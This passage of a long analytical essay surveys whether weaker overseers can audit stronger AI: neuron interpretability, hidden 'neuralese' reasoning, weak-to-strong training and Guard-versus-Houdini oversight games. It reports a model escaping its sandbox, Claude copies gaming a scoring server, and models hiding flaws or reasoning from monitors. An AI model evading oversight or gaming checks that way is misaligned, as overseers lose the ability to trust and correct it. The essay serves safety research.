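The main objection to this approach is that there is no agreed formal specification of "does not harm people". Such a specification would have to define a person, harm, and what it means for a program to cause harm. It would have to allow a surgical robot to cut people open, and determine whether a drug that saves a thousand patients and kills one is acceptable. It would also need a mathematical model of the world. Leaving one condition out of the toy specification let through a program that always answered 63, and a specification of harm would have far more conditions that could be missed.

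In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that anyone could prove in advance that a real AGI would keep to a goal such as treating humans safely. Goertzel points out that a proof based on today's physics might stop being relevant when physicists revise their theories. He suspects that such a proof is possible only for an imaginary design that needs an impossible amount of computing power.

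Tegmark and Omohundro reply that we can begin with narrower properties. They don't offer a specification for "don't drive humanity extinct", but they think it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. The Signal proof shows that people can now prove properties of this kind for widely used software. But designers of even ordinary applications can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using them, as the journalist Cade Metz notes in *Cyber Defence*.

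Narrow proofs could make an audit safer. OpenAI's model reached GitHub through a hole in its sandbox. A verified sandbox would have no such hole, provided the specification covered that route and the hardware worked as described. People could then study a dangerous system with less risk of it breaking out, though it could still try to persuade someone to help it.

Some properties are broader than they sound. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that people who want an AI that never lies should run only one that provably never lies. But lying means saying something one believes to be false, so the specification would have to define the AI's beliefs in terms of its code or its weights and activations. This is the same problem as the diamond in the vault, and people can't solve it without understanding a good deal about the system.

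Tegmark and Omohundro want people to stay in charge of the specification, with an AGI helping to make sure it leaves nothing out. But an untrustworthy helper could leave a gap that suited its own aims, and the checker would approve a program that used the gap. People would have to audit the helper first or limit themselves to specifications they can write and check on their own.

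## Do stronger systems become harder for people to understand?

People would have to read a trained network to audit a helper or prove anything useful about it. Both jobs get harder if networks become less legible as they become more capable. In his 2019 post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger wrote that Olah expected legibility to fall, then rise, then fall again as capability increased, but he warned that the post was his own interpretation of Olah's views.

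The simplest models are easy to read. A linear regression might predict the price of a house by adding a fixed amount for each square metre and each bedroom, and anyone can look up those amounts. Small neural networks are messier. Olah theorized that they lack the capacity to represent the right concepts and so use confused ones, while better networks have room for cleaner concepts. He had found InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from Google, easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker one. He guessed that this trend would continue until networks were about as capable as people, after which their concepts would still be crisp but increasingly alien.

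A superintelligence would be on the last part of the curve, where Olah expected legibility to fall. Nobody can test that part directly, but since 2019 researchers have learned a lot about whether networks first become easier to read as they get stronger, and a little about whether people can learn ideas from systems that outperform them.

### The neuron for cats and cars

For several years the evidence seemed to be against Olah's optimism. Neurons in language models responded to mixtures of unrelated things, which most of the field attributed to superposition. Even Olah said that much of a network might be "effectively unobservable dark matter", according to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*.

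In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons have a job people can understand, and that the field, himself included, had misread the evidence. Cammarata, a former collaborator of Olah's at OpenAI who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long cited it as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts together. He looked again at the pictures that activated it and decided it detects V shapes. A cat's face narrows to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he saw this in about five seconds, after thousands of hours spent studying the network.

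The new description predicts responses that "cats and cars" doesn't. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it fires for foxes' faces but not for a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These results are better evidence for the description than a pattern noticed after the fact. Even so, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does detect cats and cars, and that they have the V shape in common.

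An auditor might learn less from the new label. If a neuron responds only to cats, she knows the network has detected a cat whenever the neuron is active, but a neuron that responds to V shapes could be active because of a cat, a car or a pool table, and she has to check other neurons to find out which.

Cammarata also retracts what he considers the original example of superposition. In 2019 he and Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 where a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to pick out. He now says no later neuron does this. He never saw another circuit like it, and he doesn't know of anyone who has published one.

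InceptionV1's last layers were hard to interpret, but Cammarata blames flaws in the network's design. Engineers have since changed how they build networks so that deep layers learn better, which also makes those layers easier to interpret. When he retrained InceptionV1 with these changes, at the same size and on the same data, the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost zero to 99–100%.

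He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. This is the closest thing to a test of the early part of Olah's curve, and the result differs from Olah's prediction. The small networks' concepts are coarse rather than confused. For example, a small network has one neuron for cars in general, while a large one has separate neurons for many kinds of car.

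### Neurons that grow offshoots

Some neurons in language models seem more muddled than the one for V shapes. Cammarata explains most of them by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one function and gains related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who examined only the finished neuron could easily miss the connection, but an auditor with the versions saved during training could watch it develop.

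Some connections are invisible to anyone who lacks the right knowledge. thezvi quotes Cammarata's account of a neuron in a leading language model that fired mostly on "pr", but also on scrambled-looking strings in web addresses and on some Bengali. Cammarata thought he had finally found a neuron that responded to an arbitrary mixture of inputs. Then he decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, and found "pr" words there too.

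This finding about networks is encouraging, but it also means that whether people can understand a neuron depends on what they know. An inspector who knew no Bengali would have called this one a muddle. In a superintelligence, the connection might depend on something no human has discovered yet, and people couldn't tell such a neuron from a real muddle.

### Why 1.7% did not become 90%

The most widely shared figures seem to show that language models went from unreadable to readable in three years. In 2023, in a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI, GPT-4 described neurons and researchers tested how well the descriptions predicted activations. They counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable. In 2026 Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B have one main job. Neurons in models like this can have positive or negative activations, and each side is a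 pole. About 7% of the poles have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand another 2–4%.

| Year | What the researchers examined | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons | Neurons whose AI-written description predicted their activations well | 1.7% |
| 2026 | 500 random neurons from GPT-2 XL | Neurons with one main meaning | about 70% |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B, in preliminary audits | Poles with one main job | about 90% |

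The 1.7% and 90% figures are hard to compare fairly because they come from different models, tools and definitions of success. thezvi makes the same complaint. Hindustan Times reports two figures for GPT-2 XL, which are a fairer comparison because the network is the same. Random variation in which 500 neurons were picked would move the 70% by only about four percentage points either way, so it can't explain the difference.

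The change in definition might explain much of the difference between the 2023 and 2026 results. A neuron passed the 2023 test only if someone could use its description to predict its activations. It passes the 2026 test if it has one main meaning, which it could easily have even if its description is too vague to predict anything.

The result also depends on how many weak activations the researchers include. Cammarata describes a neuron that fires most strongly for the Titanic and more weakly for stories of other voyages, and for steam engines and other technology of the period. A researcher who looks only at the strongest activations will find one job, but could reasonably count three after including the weak ones. Cammarata acknowledges this and doesn't think a single score matters much. He says he included one because early readers felt lost without it.

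The models have probably improved as well. When Bricken and colleagues rated neurons in their small one-layer model in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't come up with any explanation for it. Cammarata thinks larger models learn narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. One of his examples is a neuron that tracks the feeling of righteousness when a cheap purchase turns out to work better than the expensive one. If he is right, single neurons become easier to understand as models grow, as Olah predicted for this part of the curve, though there are also many more of them to read.

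Cammarata also says that he found similar results in models with up to trillions of weights, including Kimi K3, and that a companion paper would give the details. This would matter because Kimi K3 is close in size to the largest models people use. The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion weights, about one-eightieth as many as Kimi K3. There is therefore much less evidence for the result in the largest models than in medium-sized ones.

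### Testing the descriptions

AI agents did much of the work in the companion paper, running experiments on each neuron and writing a short description of what it does. A separate judge model then had to predict the neuron's behaviour from the description, which is a better test than asking whether the description sounds sensible. The setup is also a small working example of AIs interpreting another AI.

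The judge could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a given passage. The comparison passages were random text, which makes the task fairly easy, and 95% is less impressive for a neuron that rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in 100 of 100,000 passages. A judge who is right 95% of the time would find 95 of those 100, but would also wrongly flag about 5,000 others.

In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues used the description to stand in for the neuron. They switched the neuron off, which made the model slightly worse, and then put in activations that the judge had predicted from the description, one token at a time. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair, at least where the neuron was strongly active. An AI could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens,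 which would have been very unlikely if the descriptions were plausible but wrong.

The descriptions are best for strong activations, which account for most of the model's performance. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations at each step raised the model's error by only 2.9%. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to understand what the model usually does. An auditor has more reason for caution, because the 2.9% is an average. A hidden aim that rarely affected the model's behavior could depend entirely on weak activations, and removing them would still barely change that average.

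Most of the people who measured this work for Goodfire, a company that would benefit from the result. Goodfire was worth $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Some of the warmest praise came from OpenAI staff, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had been discussing acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it.

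Similar results from a rival company are therefore useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a version of Llama responds to a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It pushes the model towards the word "John" in both cases, which connects two questions that seem unrelated. An earlier automated description of the neuron, based on when it activates, didn't mention the name.

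Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases, and that a single fact is usually spread over many neurons. To make the model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, though most of these represented something related to the fact. So an auditor can interpret individual neurons, but she has to combine many of them to recover one fact.

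### Would readable neurons reveal a plan?

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the essay interesting but thought it did little to change the big picture. He considered its definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose, and several of its examples still looked to him like mixtures of meanings. He added that even if every neuron had a perfect label, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fired together with a neuron for socks.

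A less exotic example is a model with neurons labeled "vaults", "alarms", "guards", "night shifts" and "getaway cars". All five might be active when the model is writing a crime novel, advising a bank on security or planning a robbery. Every label would be correct in all three cases, but the auditor needs to know how the concepts relate to one another and to what the model does next, and she can't learn that from the labels.

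She can't check every combination of neurons either. GPT-2 XL, which is tiny by current standards, has about 47 billion pairs, and a plan could easily involve more than two neurons.

An auditor who detects only some of a model's concepts can also miss a harmful plan. In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Nanda no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. The interview's summary suggests that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people muddle through, if they combine it with other methods. If this means that an auditor has an independent 81% chance of detecting each active concept, she would detect at least one of the five concepts in the robbery almost every time, but all five only about 35% of the time. If she sees only "vault" and "night shift", she has no reason to suspect anything.

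Cammarata answers this by comparing a network to a crossword, where each word someone fills in makes the others easier. On this view, understanding the whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts that matter most for safety. An auditor who knew what every neuron does could follow the connections among the five concepts and see whether they led to a story or to an action. Cammarata also expects "deception" to consist of many smaller mechanisms that people can find only by looking. He suggests this might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls the idea highly speculative.

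Other researchers are much less convinced. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. His estimate doesn't necessarily contradict Cammarata's 90%, because the two figures measure different things. It may be possible to describe most neurons briefly even though nobody has done so or worked out how they combine.

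Eliezer Yudkowsky replied with a parable and didn't accept the essay's conclusions, according to IBTimes UK, though thezvi thinks he became slightly less pessimistic. A small change seems about right. The new work makes it more likely that auditors can find readable parts in a large network, but Yudkowsky's argument didn't depend on that being impossible. He worries that human inspectors couldn't understand the thoughts of a much smarter system, and none of the models in these studies is anywhere near that level.

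### Reasoning that nobody writes down

Written reasoning was becoming a less reliable guide even as neurons started to look more readable. Reports in 2026 described Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Cea mai nouă teorie despre „neuronii” IA influențează temerile*, from the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV, reported a warning from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that AI agents might now be able to hide their visible reasoning.

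Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains why written reasoning was so informative. A leading language model has roughly 100 layers, and each token passes through them once. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model writes an intermediate result as text, reads it back in, and continues. Developers adopted this to make models more capable, but it also happened to make them safer, because any long reasoning had to be written in words people could read.

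A developer can remove this bottleneck by sending the last layer's result, a list of thousands of numbers, straight back to the first layer, so the model never has to turn it into words. This is called "neuralese recurrence". Astral Codex Ten reports that developers have now built something of this kind, though it may not be quite the version described in *AI 2027*.

The list of numbers can carry far more information than a word can. If a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, one token can hold at most about 17 bits. A list of 5,000 16-bit numbers can hold 80,000 bits, almost 5,000 times as much. A model won't use all of that capacity, but its reasoning needs to be simplified much less. The model can also reason for longer without producing text. A 100-layer model that goes round the loop ten times before writing a word has done 1,000 layers' worth of processing that no one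 can read as text.

This makes a stronger system harder to understand for a reason that Olah's curve leaves out. Even if a model's concepts are familiar to people, it could think "hack the website" without ever writing it down. Developers could choose a less capable model that has to write its reasoning down, but they will be reluctant to if their competitors don't.

Even in a model without such a loop, written reasoning covers only a fraction of what happens inside it. Anthropic's July 2026 "global workspace" paper found that only a small part of a model's internal activity readily translates into words. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain does most of its work in separate processes, and that people can report only the information that reaches a shared workspace.

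The rest of the activity isn't necessarily suspicious. People can't describe how they keep their balance on a bicycle either, and that doesn't mean they are hiding something. The finding is also compatible with Cammarata's. Researchers can often describe what a neuron does by running thousands of inputs and looking for a pattern, but that is different from putting into words everything the model is doing at one moment. An auditor could therefore have an accurate English translation of the model's thoughts that still leaves out most of what was going on.

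### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

If a superintelligence's concepts are crisp but alien, people might still be able to learn them. This possibility also interested Olah as the basis for a "microscope AI". People would train a network on data and then look inside it for new knowledge, but never use it to act in the world. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* reports that he didn't expect such systems to be competitive, but chess has provided a small test of whether people can learn from a network this way.

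In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became much better than any human. They searched its activations for directions that distinguished the plan it preferred from plausible alternatives. Each direction was a candidate for an idea that AlphaZero uses to choose its moves.

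The team then filtered the candidates by comparing AlphaZero's games with human games and keeping directions that seemed characteristic of AlphaZero. They also checked that a student, an earlier and weaker version of AlphaZero, could learn each idea. They trained it on example positions and tested whether it then chose better moves in other positions that involved the same idea.

Four leading grandmasters took the course. They first tried to find the best moves in a set of positions without help, then saw the moves AlphaZero would have played, and finally tried new positions based on the same ideas. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set, by 6, 16, 25 and 42 percentage points.

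A sample of four people is very small, and with only about a dozen positions in each round, a gain of 6 points is roughly one extra correct answer. The average improvement is still large for players who had already spent most of their lives on chess. Human experts seem able to learn at least some of what a superhuman system knows, even though nobody had thought of it before.

We can't tell from the study how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is like this. The team discarded ideas that the weaker network failed to learn, so the grandmasters never saw the ones they were least likely to understand. Chess is also a convenient subject because AlphaZero can identify the best move, and a player can get better at finding such moves without being able to explain them. An auditor who found an unfamiliar idea would need to understand its purpose. Sensing when the system was about to use it would help her,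 but she might still not know whether it was dangerous.

### Checking a proof and understanding it

In 2026 AI gave mathematicians new results to learn from too, and their experience shows that people can check a result well before they understand it.

The clearest case is the Jacobian conjecture. It concerns rules that use only addition, subtraction and multiplication to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length, such as

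(x, y) → (x + y², y)

This rule has an inverse of the same kind, (x, y) → (x − y², y), which takes any output back to its input. Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the rule stretches space near each point, is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that whenever the determinant of such a rule is the same nonzero number everywhere, the rule has an inverse of the same kind.

Refuting the Jacobian conjecture needs a rule with a constant determinant that sends two different inputs to the same output, because the output then doesn't determine the input. By July 2026, people working with Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample in three dimensions. Anyone with algebra software can check it by multiplying out the determinant and plugging in the two inputs. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it was extremely quick to verify and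 highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

A check of that kind doesn't show why the rule works, how anyone might have thought of it, or whether there are others like it. Tao's "digestion" was separate work that someone had to do after the conjecture was settled.

The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture took more effort to check because people had to follow its argument step by step. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he thought the number could grow only slightly faster than n. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's model produced the disproof in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians had verified it by the end of that month.

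OpenAI released an AI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October 2026, along with a version for the proof checker Lean. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computer science. Because a computer could check the proof, people could be sure that the result was correct before any of them understood it.

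Specialists seem to have grasped the main idea fairly quickly. In *The Mathocalypse*, a blog post from the same month, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. Recognising a construction as new is only the start of understanding it, and it may be a long time before people can use it as easily as older methods. But specialists took only a few weeks to see what was new in a proof that had eluded everyone, which supports Christiano's hope that people can learn a system's concepts much faster than they could have discovered them.

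These mathematicians had advantages that auditors wouldn't have. They knew what question the AI had answered, because people had posed it decades before. The AI had written its answer as a proof, which is a form of explanation, and the check would have exposed a mistake. An auditor may not know what question to ask, the network hasn't produced an explanation for her, and if she misunderstands an idea, there may be no check to reveal it.

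Halting the system would help with ideas that people can learn, but only slowly. Suppose the system has one important new idea a day and a team of experts needs a month to understand each one. Keeping up would take about thirty teams. With only ten, the backlog would grow for as long as the system kept running, but once it stopped, the teams could work through a year's worth of ideas in about three years.

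## Can a weaker model judge a stronger one?

Most members of those teams would probably be AIs, and under the proposal they would be less capable than the system they were studying. Researchers can already test how much this matters by having one model explain, teach or guard another and varying the capability gap between them.

### GPT-4 reads GPT-2

In the best-known experiment with an AI interpreter, the stronger model interpreted the weaker one. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much older and weaker OpenAI model.

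*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) explains how it worked. GPT-2 XL processed 50,000 samples of text. For each neuron, GPT-4 saw the 20 samples that activated it most, along with the activations, and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. Another copy of GPT-4, the simulator, then received the explanation and some text without the activations, and predicted how active the neuron would be on each token. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a useless explanation. For example, if the real activations on four tokens are 0, 8, 0 and 6, and the simulator predicts 0, 9, 1 and 5, the score is 0.97.

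Only about one in 300 explanations, just over 1,000 in total, scored at least 0.8, according to OpenAI's announcement of the same name, and most of the neurons they described weren't very interesting. The researchers also found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 didn't explain well. The 1.7% figure that Cammarata later compared with his own results must come from a lower threshold.

The team then varied the strength of each model. Stronger interpreters wrote better explanations, but the improvement was slow, and even GPT-4 did worse than people. The subject's size had a much bigger effect, and Atkinson and Feucht write that scores "plummet" as the subject grows. If these trends continued, and interpreters and subjects improved at the same rate, each generation would understand its successor less well than the previous generation had understood it.

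There are good reasons not to extend the trends that far. OpenAI suspected that larger models scored badly because their later layers are harder to explain, which could be a weakness of the method. By 2026, Tigges and colleagues were using AI agents that could run their own experiments to get much better descriptions of a model with more than 20 times as many weights as GPT-2 XL. Even in 2023, scores depended heavily on what GPT-4 had to explain. In one layer, the average neuron scored 0.147 on a version of the test that included the samples with the strongest activations. When the researchers instead searched that layer for directions that were easy to explain, using the same interpreter and subject, the average rose to 0.718.

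A high score can also be misleading. A neuron that is active on full stops might make the model start the next word with a capital letter, or it might count sentences. The explanation "active on full stops" would predict its activations equally well either way, but an auditor needs to know which it does. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether each neuron was active on all text about its supposed concept and no other text, and whether changing the neuron changed how the model handled that concept. Even the explanations GPT-4 was most confident in had problems.

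The main limitation for the proposal is that a later model was interpreting an earlier one. GPT-4 is thought to have more than a thousand times as many weights as GPT-2 XL. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works* points out that relying on the stronger model is a problem if nobody knows whether it is trustworthy, and quotes the researchers' hope that "smaller trustworthy models" could eventually do the interpreting. Transluce's small Llama model lends some support to that hope, at least for describing single neurons.

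### Weak teachers and strong students

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI's Superalignment team, tested whether a strong model could learn a task from a weaker model's flawed answers and still outperform the weaker model. The proposal also pairs a weaker model with a stronger one, but it uses the weaker model as an interpreter rather than a teacher.

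Suppose the task is to decide whether film reviews are favourable. The researchers train a small model on correct answers, and it gets 60% of new reviews right. It then labels a fresh set of reviews, mistakes included, and a large model trains on those labels. If the large model copied its teacher perfectly, it would also score 60%. Suppose it scores 75%, and that it would have scored 85% if it had trained on correct answers. The team's measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

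PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best possible score − teacher's score)

In this example, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (85 − 60) = 0.6, so the student recovered 60% of the gap. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the teacher's mistakes didn't lower the student's score.

The student can beat its teacher because it has already learned a lot about reviews from the text it was trained on. The labels mainly show it which question to answer. Burns and colleagues were hopeful about supervising superhuman models for the same reason. People might not need to teach such a model what honest or safe behaviour is if they could get it to use what it had already learned.

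The team tried this on models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. Students almost always beat their teachers, but the effect of using a stronger student depended on the task. On 22 language tasks, stronger students recovered more of the performance gap, and GPT-4 typically recovered about half of it with a GPT-2-level teacher. On chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40% of the gap when they were close to their teachers in ability, but this share fell as the student got stronger and was near zero with the weakest teachers.

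Results were worst on the task most like judging an AI's behaviour, predicting which of several ChatGPT answers people would prefer. Companies use such predictions to train their assistants. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the teacher was nearly as strong as the student.

One way Burns and colleagues improved on this was to reward the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's. For the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the typical PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The reward helps because the student is usually right when it disagrees with the teacher. But an auditor couldn't assume that about a model that might be hiding something, and training such a model to overrule its supervisor could be a bad mistake.

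The team also tested a chain of models in chess, where a small model taught a slightly larger one, which taught a larger one still, and so on. The largest model learned more this way than when the smallest taught it directly. This is the most direct experimental support for taking small steps, though all the models in the chain were trying to do the task they had been given.

In these experiments, the teacher answers the questions as well as it can, and the researchers measure whether the student's answers are right. The teacher never looks inside the student, but an interpreter has to find out what the stronger model knows or intends. A student could score 100% on the film reviews and still have a hidden aim that never affected those answers.

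Developers would be doing both jobs at once if they used weak labels to train a strong model to report honestly on itself. That is much like training the reporter in the vault example and has the same danger. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), which announced the results, warns that future models may imitate human errors more easily than today's strong models imitate weak models' errors.

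### Nine copies of Claude and a known score

By 2026, AIs could do this kind of research themselves. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways for a weak model to teach a strong one. Each copy could run experiments, share results on a forum, and submit methods to a server that returned each method's PGR.

Two human researchers had spent seven days improving the best existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 after another five days, working a total of 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. They made much more progress when each had a slightly different starting point, even a vague one, because copies given the same instructions quickly settled on similar ideas.

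The best method also worked on tasks that Claude hadn't seen during the research, with a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best method scored 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its normal training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement. The research had used a strong model with only four billion weights and a teacher with half a billion. Anthropic thinks its automated researchers tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they are given.

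The copies also tried to cheat. In mathematics, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it bypassed the teacher and had the student pick that answer. In coding, where the student had to predict whether a program worked, a copy found that it could run the program instead. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries.

This is impressive evidence that AIs can speed up research on supervising stronger models. But Claude was far stronger than either the teacher or the student, and it could check its ideas against a server that held the right answers. Nobody will have such a server for a superintelligence, though someone could build one for questions that people can already answer and hope that the best methods also work on the rest. The failure on Sonnet 4 is a reason for caution, but Anthropic tried only one method and suspects the trial's limitations were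 to blame.

### Guards and Houdinis

The students in all these experiments were not trying to fool their teachers. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied the case where the stronger model is an opponent. They had models play games in which a "Houdini" model tries to evade a "Guard" model's oversight, and measured how the results changed with each model's strength.

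They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

so equal players each win half the time, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven. Each model got separate ratings as a Guard and as a Houdini. Engels and colleagues compared these with the model's general ability, for which they used its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. A general gap of 400 points means that people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

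Engels and colleagues expected skill at any game to be flat at first, rise with general ability, and flatten again once a player can't improve. A toddler has no chance at chess, for example, and two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw. The final plateau matters a great deal for superintelligence because greater intelligence stops helping there, with proof checking as an extreme case. They didn't assume such a limit when calculating the success rates below.

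| Game | What the Guard has to do | As models get stronger | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Vote out a secret killer among the players | Both improve, the villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a flaw that the Houdini hid in a program | Both improve, the Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
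| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Guards improve, escaping AIs hardly do | 9.4% |

A judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time, so the figure for Debate is less encouraging than it looks. These rates already assume a chain in which each model, once checked, becomes the next Guard, with the best number of steps for each game. They are lower when the gap is larger.

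The trends within the games are more encouraging than the rates. In three of the four games, greater ability helps the Guard more than the Houdini. Backdoor Code is the exception because stronger Houdinis are more likely to write a flaw that works. Among working flaws, those written by stronger Houdinis were no more likely to get past the Guard. This would be very good news for auditors if it held for real sabotage, but the flaws in the game were short and often obvious to people.

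### How many steps should a chain have?

Engels and colleagues also used their ratings to work out the best number of steps in a chain. Adding steps makes the gap between each model and the next smaller, but it also adds chances to fail.

The mathematics is simplest if a point of general ability adds one point of skill to both sides. Let D be the total gap in general ability, n the number of steps, and A the Guard's advantage, meaning how many points higher it would be rated than an equally able Houdini. The chain then succeeds with probability

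[1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))]ⁿ

Suppose the total gap is 800 points.

| Steps | Gap at each step | Success if the Guard has a 400-point advantage | Success if it has no advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 400 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 200 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 100 | 27% | 0.03% |

When the Guard has a 400-point advantage, four steps are best. Using more steps narrows the ability gap at each one, but this doesn't make up for the risk each extra step adds, because the Guard loses one game in eleven even to a Houdini of equal ability. Without an advantage, every extra step lowers the chance of success, and Engels and colleagues proved that a single step is best, although even that is very unlikely to succeed.

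When the game strongly favours the Guard, the best number of steps is about D × 2.3/400, or one for every 174 points. If two models are that far apart, people would prefer the stronger one's answer about 73% of the time. The best step is therefore fairly large, which suggests that developers can't make a chain as safe as they like just by making the steps smaller.

The Guard's advantage matters most. The Guard needs an advantage of about 510 points for a handover to succeed with a probability of 0.95 when the two models are equally able, and more if the subject is stronger. The proposal can be seen as an attempt to create this advantage by giving the interpreter access to the subject's internals, many copies of itself and plenty of time. The Guards in these games had none of these and had to judge by what the Houdinis wrote or did. Low success rates in the games therefore don't show that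 a real audit would fail, but nobody has measured how many points access to a model's internals adds.

There are other reasons not to take the percentages literally. Engels and colleagues measured single games and calculated the results for a chain by assuming that failures at different steps are independent. They also told the Houdinis to misbehave instead of training them to, so the models may have been worse at it than a model with its own aims. Better measurements are more likely to confirm the main result, that small steps help only when the task already favours the overseer, than any of the percentages.

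### Different inspectors, the same mistakes

A second model could help an overseer somewhat if it made different mistakes from the first. Suppose two inspectors each judge 90% of cases correctly. If their mistakes are independent, they will both be right in 81% of cases and both be wrong in 1%, so they will agree in 82%.

Now suppose the two inspectors agree in 91% of cases. That is 9 points above the 82% expected by chance, out of a possible 18, so researchers would rate the consistency of their errors at 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Both inspectors are wrong in 5.5% of cases. The second inspector therefore misses more than half of what the first one missed, while an independent one would miss a tenth.

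Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to account for which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is. They applied it to 130 language models answering multiple-choice questions, and compared each model with others of similar ability from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes.

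Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges favour models that resemble them. One judge, a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 72 billion weights, marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a large Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%. The bias extended to similar models from other companies. It remained for all nine judges after the researchers adjusted for each model's actual accuracy, though it was weaker for the best judges.

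In 12 pairings of a weak teacher with a strong student, the student also learned more on tasks where the two made different mistakes, because the teacher then knew some things that the student didn't. Goel and colleagues warn that these are correlations, and that they don't yet know why models' mistakes are becoming more alike. The models they tested were also much weaker than the best models of 2026.

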